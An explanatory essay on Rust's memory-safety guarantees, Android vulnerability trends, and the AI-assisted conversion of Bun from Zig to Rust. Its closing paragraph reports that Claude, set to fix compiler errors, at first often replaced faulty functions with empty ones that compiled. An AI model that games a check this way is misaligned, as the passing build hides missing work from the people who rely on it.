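In Rust, each piece of memory has one owner, here `name`, and the program frees the memory when the owner goes away. Other parts of the program can borrow it, as `visitor` does, but nothing may free it while a borrower still needs it. The third line would free memory that the fourth line uses, so the compiler reports an error.

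A second rule lets either several borrowers read a piece of memory or one borrower change it, but not both at once. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) lists an example of the kind of bug this rule prevents. Part of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, kept pointers into a table. A user's code could make the table rearrange itself during an operation, which left the pointers leading to freed memory.

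The compiler applies these rules without any list of past bugs. It checks the program without running it, so its result holds for every input. In effect it is an allowlist, since it accepts only programs it can show to be safe and rejects some harmless ones too. Some checks must happen while the program runs. For example, the position a program looks up in a list may depend on the input, so Rust adds a check that stops the program if the position is out of range. That is still a failure, but a crash is much less useful to an attacker than control of the program's memory.

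### What the compiler can't check

Programs sometimes need to do things that the compiler can't verify, such as controlling hardware or calling a library written in C. Rust programmers put such code in blocks marked `unsafe` and must check for themselves that it follows Rust's safety rules.

Sumner gives an example from the conversion of Bun to Rust. The new code called a C library to close a connection. The library would do this a moment later, using a piece of memory and then freeing it. But the Rust code freed that memory as soon as it had made the call, so the library would have used freed memory and then freed it again. The code compiled because the compiler couldn't detect that the library had kept the memory's address. An AI reviewer noticed the mistake before release.

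The compiler also can't check whether a program does what it is meant to do. Another of Bun's new bugs came from a line that added a file to a list while checking a result. In the original Zig code, the line ran in every version of the program, but the nearly identical Rust line ran only in test versions, so the released program never added the file. This broke a feature for web developers, though the code followed all the memory rules.

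### Android since 2019

Google kept most of Android's existing C and C++ code and wrote more of the new code in the memory-safe languages Rust, Java and Kotlin. The table combines figures from Google (2022), Google's *Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities at the Source* (2024) and Vander Stoep's *Rust in Android* (2025).

| Year | Memory-safety vulnerabilities | Share of all Android vulnerabilities |
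|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 223 | 76% |
| 2022 | 85 | 36% |
| 2024 | 36 (projected from 27 by September) | 24% |
| 2025 | No count given | Below 20% |

In 2023 the share fell but the number rose slightly, which Google attributes to an unusually high number of reports that year.

The drop in the memory-safety share exaggerates the early progress, because the figures imply that other vulnerabilities rose from about 70 in 2019 to about 150 in 2022. If they had stayed at 70, the memory-safety share in 2022 would have been 55% instead of 36%. The number of memory-safety vulnerabilities is a better measure, and it fell by 84% in five years.

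That drop matters more than an equal drop in most other kinds of bug would. In 2022, memory-safety bugs made up 36% of Android's vulnerabilities, but 86% of the critical ones and 89% of the remotely exploitable ones.

The difference in density is even larger. Vander Stoep estimates that Android's C and C++ code has historically had about 1,000 memory-safety vulnerabilities per million lines. Google had found one in about five million lines of Rust, or 0.2 per million. It was in the image library CrabbyAVIF, and Google fixed it before any public release. Android's memory allocator would also have made it unexploitable, because it places inaccessible regions around large blocks of memory.

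A rate based on one case is very uncertain, but even the 95% upper limit is about 0.95 per million lines, roughly a thousandth of the rate for C and C++. Two biases favour Rust. Testers have had less time to find bugs in the newer code. Also, Google's 2022 article gave 1,000 or more as the figure for "many" C and C++ components, such as media and Bluetooth, which may be worse than average. But if the C and C++ figure were ten times too high and testers had found only a third of the Rust bugs, Rust's density would still be more than 150 times lower.

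The same figures suggest that unsafe blocks are a smaller problem than they might seem. About 4% of Android's Rust code, or 200,000 lines, is in these blocks. If they had as many vulnerabilities per line as C and C++ code, they would contain about 200. Vander Stoep suggests that they have fewer because most of Rust's checks still apply inside them, they are small enough to understand in isolation, and reviewers look at them more carefully.

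### Why the old code could stay

Most of Android's code was still in memory-unsafe languages in 2024. Google attributes the fall in vulnerabilities to the age of that code. Most vulnerabilities are in new or recently changed code, and they become rarer as people find and fix them.

The main evidence comes from *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues, 2022), which estimated how long 5,914 vulnerabilities had been in the code of 11 open-source projects before somebody fixed them. The average was about four years, from about two in Chromium to seven in OpenSSL. The lifetimes roughly followed an exponential distribution, as they would if people found the same fraction of the remaining vulnerabilities every year. For that distribution, an average of four years corresponds to a half-life of about 2.8 years.

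Suppose, for a simpler example, that the half-life is two years. Programmers add 100 memory-safety bugs a year to a large program, and testers find 100 a year, with about 290 always waiting to be found. Testers also find 50 bugs of other kinds each year. The team then switches all new code to Rust and leaves the old code alone. If we ignore the few memory bugs in the Rust code, the number that testers find t years later is 100 × 2^(−t/2):

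| Years after the switch | Memory-safety bugs found per year | Other bugs found per year | Memory-safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 50 | 67% |
| 2 | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| 4 | 25 | 50 | 33% |
| 6 | 12.5 | 50 | 20% |

After six years, only about 36 of the 290 bugs remain, although nobody rewrote any of the old code. With more testing but without the switch, the team would have found 100 bugs a year in the long run, as in the earlier example of a new testing tool.

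Decay probably doesn't explain all of Android's improvement. If Android had stopped adding unsafe code entirely in 2019, its 223 vulnerabilities a year would have fallen to about 30 by 2024, assuming the average lifetime of 2.5 years that Google uses in its simulation. The projected number for 2024 was 36, even though Android had kept adding unsafe code. In 2022, only about 21% of its new code in C, C++ and Rust was in Rust. Google suggests that its other work on the safety of C and C++ may have helped. It is cautious about cause and effect, but points out that other projects with similar testing tools had seen no comparable shift.

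In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues found separate support for the effect of age. Both projects became less vulnerable over the years, but their newer developers did not necessarily write more secure code.

The argument's weak point is that a bug's lifetime is known only if somebody has found the bug. The half-life therefore describes how fast people found bugs with the tools they had. A better tool can find many bugs in code that seemed to have few left, as happened with Firefox in 2026. Gaynor argues in *You can't bug fix your way out of the vulnpocalypse* that each such advance overturns earlier beliefs about how many vulnerabilities exist.

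Android may be going through the same thing. The Hacker News' *Google Issues Patches for Critical Android Flaw That Could Allow RCE* (2026) reports that Google fixed 216 Android flaws in November 2026, compared with around 20 a month in 2022. The two counts may not cover the same components, but the difference is very large. Kovacs's *Google: AI Is Changing the Pace and Profile of Vulnerability Discovery* (2026) reports that Google has also found that vulnerabilities discovered by AI are more likely to let an attacker run code remotely. Such vulnerabilities have mostly been memory-safety bugs, so the share of memory-safety bugs could rise again while testers work through the old C and C++ code. That would mean the old code was less safe than its age suggested, but it would not be evidence against Rust.

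### Rewriting old code with AI

The case for rewriting old code is stronger if it still has many bugs. Google advised against rewriting older code in 2024, because it had fewer vulnerabilities and the returns would diminish. Mozilla has used Rust for years but says it can't stop everything to rewrite decades of C++.

Bun's conversion to Rust shows how much the cost of such conversions has fallen. The original had 535,496 lines of Zig, a language in which programmers manage memory themselves, as in C. In May 2026, Jarred Sumner used Anthropic's model Claude to translate the program in 11 days, supervising up to 64 copies at a time. The model use would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's usual prices, or 31 cents a line. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year. He works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, but the program is widely used, so outsiders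 can check how well it works.

Bun's tests are written in TypeScript and make more than a million checks, so the team could run the same tests on the old program and the new one, an advantage many projects lack. In ISRG's *Vulnerabilities and Best Practices in an LLM World* (2026), Josh Aas expects AI to make such conversions much easier, particularly for projects with thorough tests. A team without such tests would have little protection against changes in what the program does. Sumner still counts 19 known regressions in Bun's conversion, all since fixed.

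The conversion also left some unsafe code. About 27,000 of the 780,000 lines of Rust are in unsafe blocks, mostly because Bun relies on libraries in C and C++, including the engine that runs JavaScript. Those libraries can still have all the old kinds of memory bug. Bun's new version fixes 128 bugs from the last Zig version, but some are as minor as help text in the wrong colour, so the total is weak evidence about memory safety.

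One of the 19 regressions illustrates the benefit of a memory-safe language. The translation carried over a mistake that could make the program write one position past the end of a list, and an unrelated error made this much more likely. On Mac and Linux, the old program was compiled without checks for such writes and could have corrupted its memory. The Rust version stopped with an error message instead.

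### Other classes and other assumptions

Mozilla points out that Rust deals with only "certain (very common) classes of vulnerabilities", and Android still has other kinds. But teams can remove some other classes in a similar way.

Gaynor describes an old web application in which every database query was open to SQL injection, an attack in which text a user types into a form becomes part of a database command. Fixing the queries one by one would have taken a very long time, so the team wrote one function that kept commands and user text apart, moved every query to it, and added an automatic check that rejected any other way of querying the database. This fixed thousands of vulnerabilities in a week or two and stopped programmers from adding new ones. By Gaynor's count, this kind of fix is possible for six of the ten most common causes of known exploited vulnerabilities in 2025.

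Formal verification extends the idea to properties that an ordinary compiler doesn't check. Its users write down exactly what a program must do and prove mathematically that it does. Saxe objects that a proof holds only while its assumptions do. In Saxe's example, a team proves that a function can't leak secrets or change protected files as long as its input is safe. The program then gives the function data from trusted websites. If an attacker takes over one of those websites, the data may become unsafe, and the proof, though still correct, would no longer apply.

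Rust's guarantee is conditional too, because it assumes that the code in unsafe blocks follows the rules. That assumption was false in the example of the C library. It is still easier to examine than the assumption about websites, which depends on which sites attackers will take over in the future, because unsafe blocks are marked in the code and programmers can search for every one.

### Failures with an exact definition

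Memory safety is a favourable case because a machine can apply its definition before the program runs. Whether a program uses memory after freeing it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, and the compiler can rule it out for all inputs at once. The failures of AI models vary a great deal in this respect:

| Failure | Exact definition? | Can a machine check for it in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| Memory bug in code that a model writes | Yes | Yes, in Rust outside unsafe blocks |
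| Invented package name | Yes | Yes, by looking it up in the registry |
| Invented court case or paper | Yes | Yes, if a complete index exists |
| Wrong birthday | Yes | Only if somebody has recorded the right one |
| Picture altered to fool a classifier | Only for a stated kind and size of change | For some pictures, with randomized smoothing |
| Move that loses a winning position in Go | Yes | Rarely, because there are too many continuations |
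| Answer that helps someone make a weapon | No | No, filters can only estimate it |
| Harmful plan by a system with a goal | No | No |

An exact definition isn't enough, as the game of Go shows. Its rules determine who has won, but only at the end of the game, and no program can examine every way a game might continue. With weapons and harmful plans, the difficulty starts with the definition, because people have to judge each case and may disagree.

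Even an exact check covers only what its definition includes. A package can exist and still contain malware, and a real court case may not support the argument that cites it. Bun's conversion had a similar problem. The compiler reported about 16,000 errors, and when Sumner had Claude work on them, Claude at first often replaced the faulty functions with empty ones. These compiled because a function that does nothing can't misuse memory.
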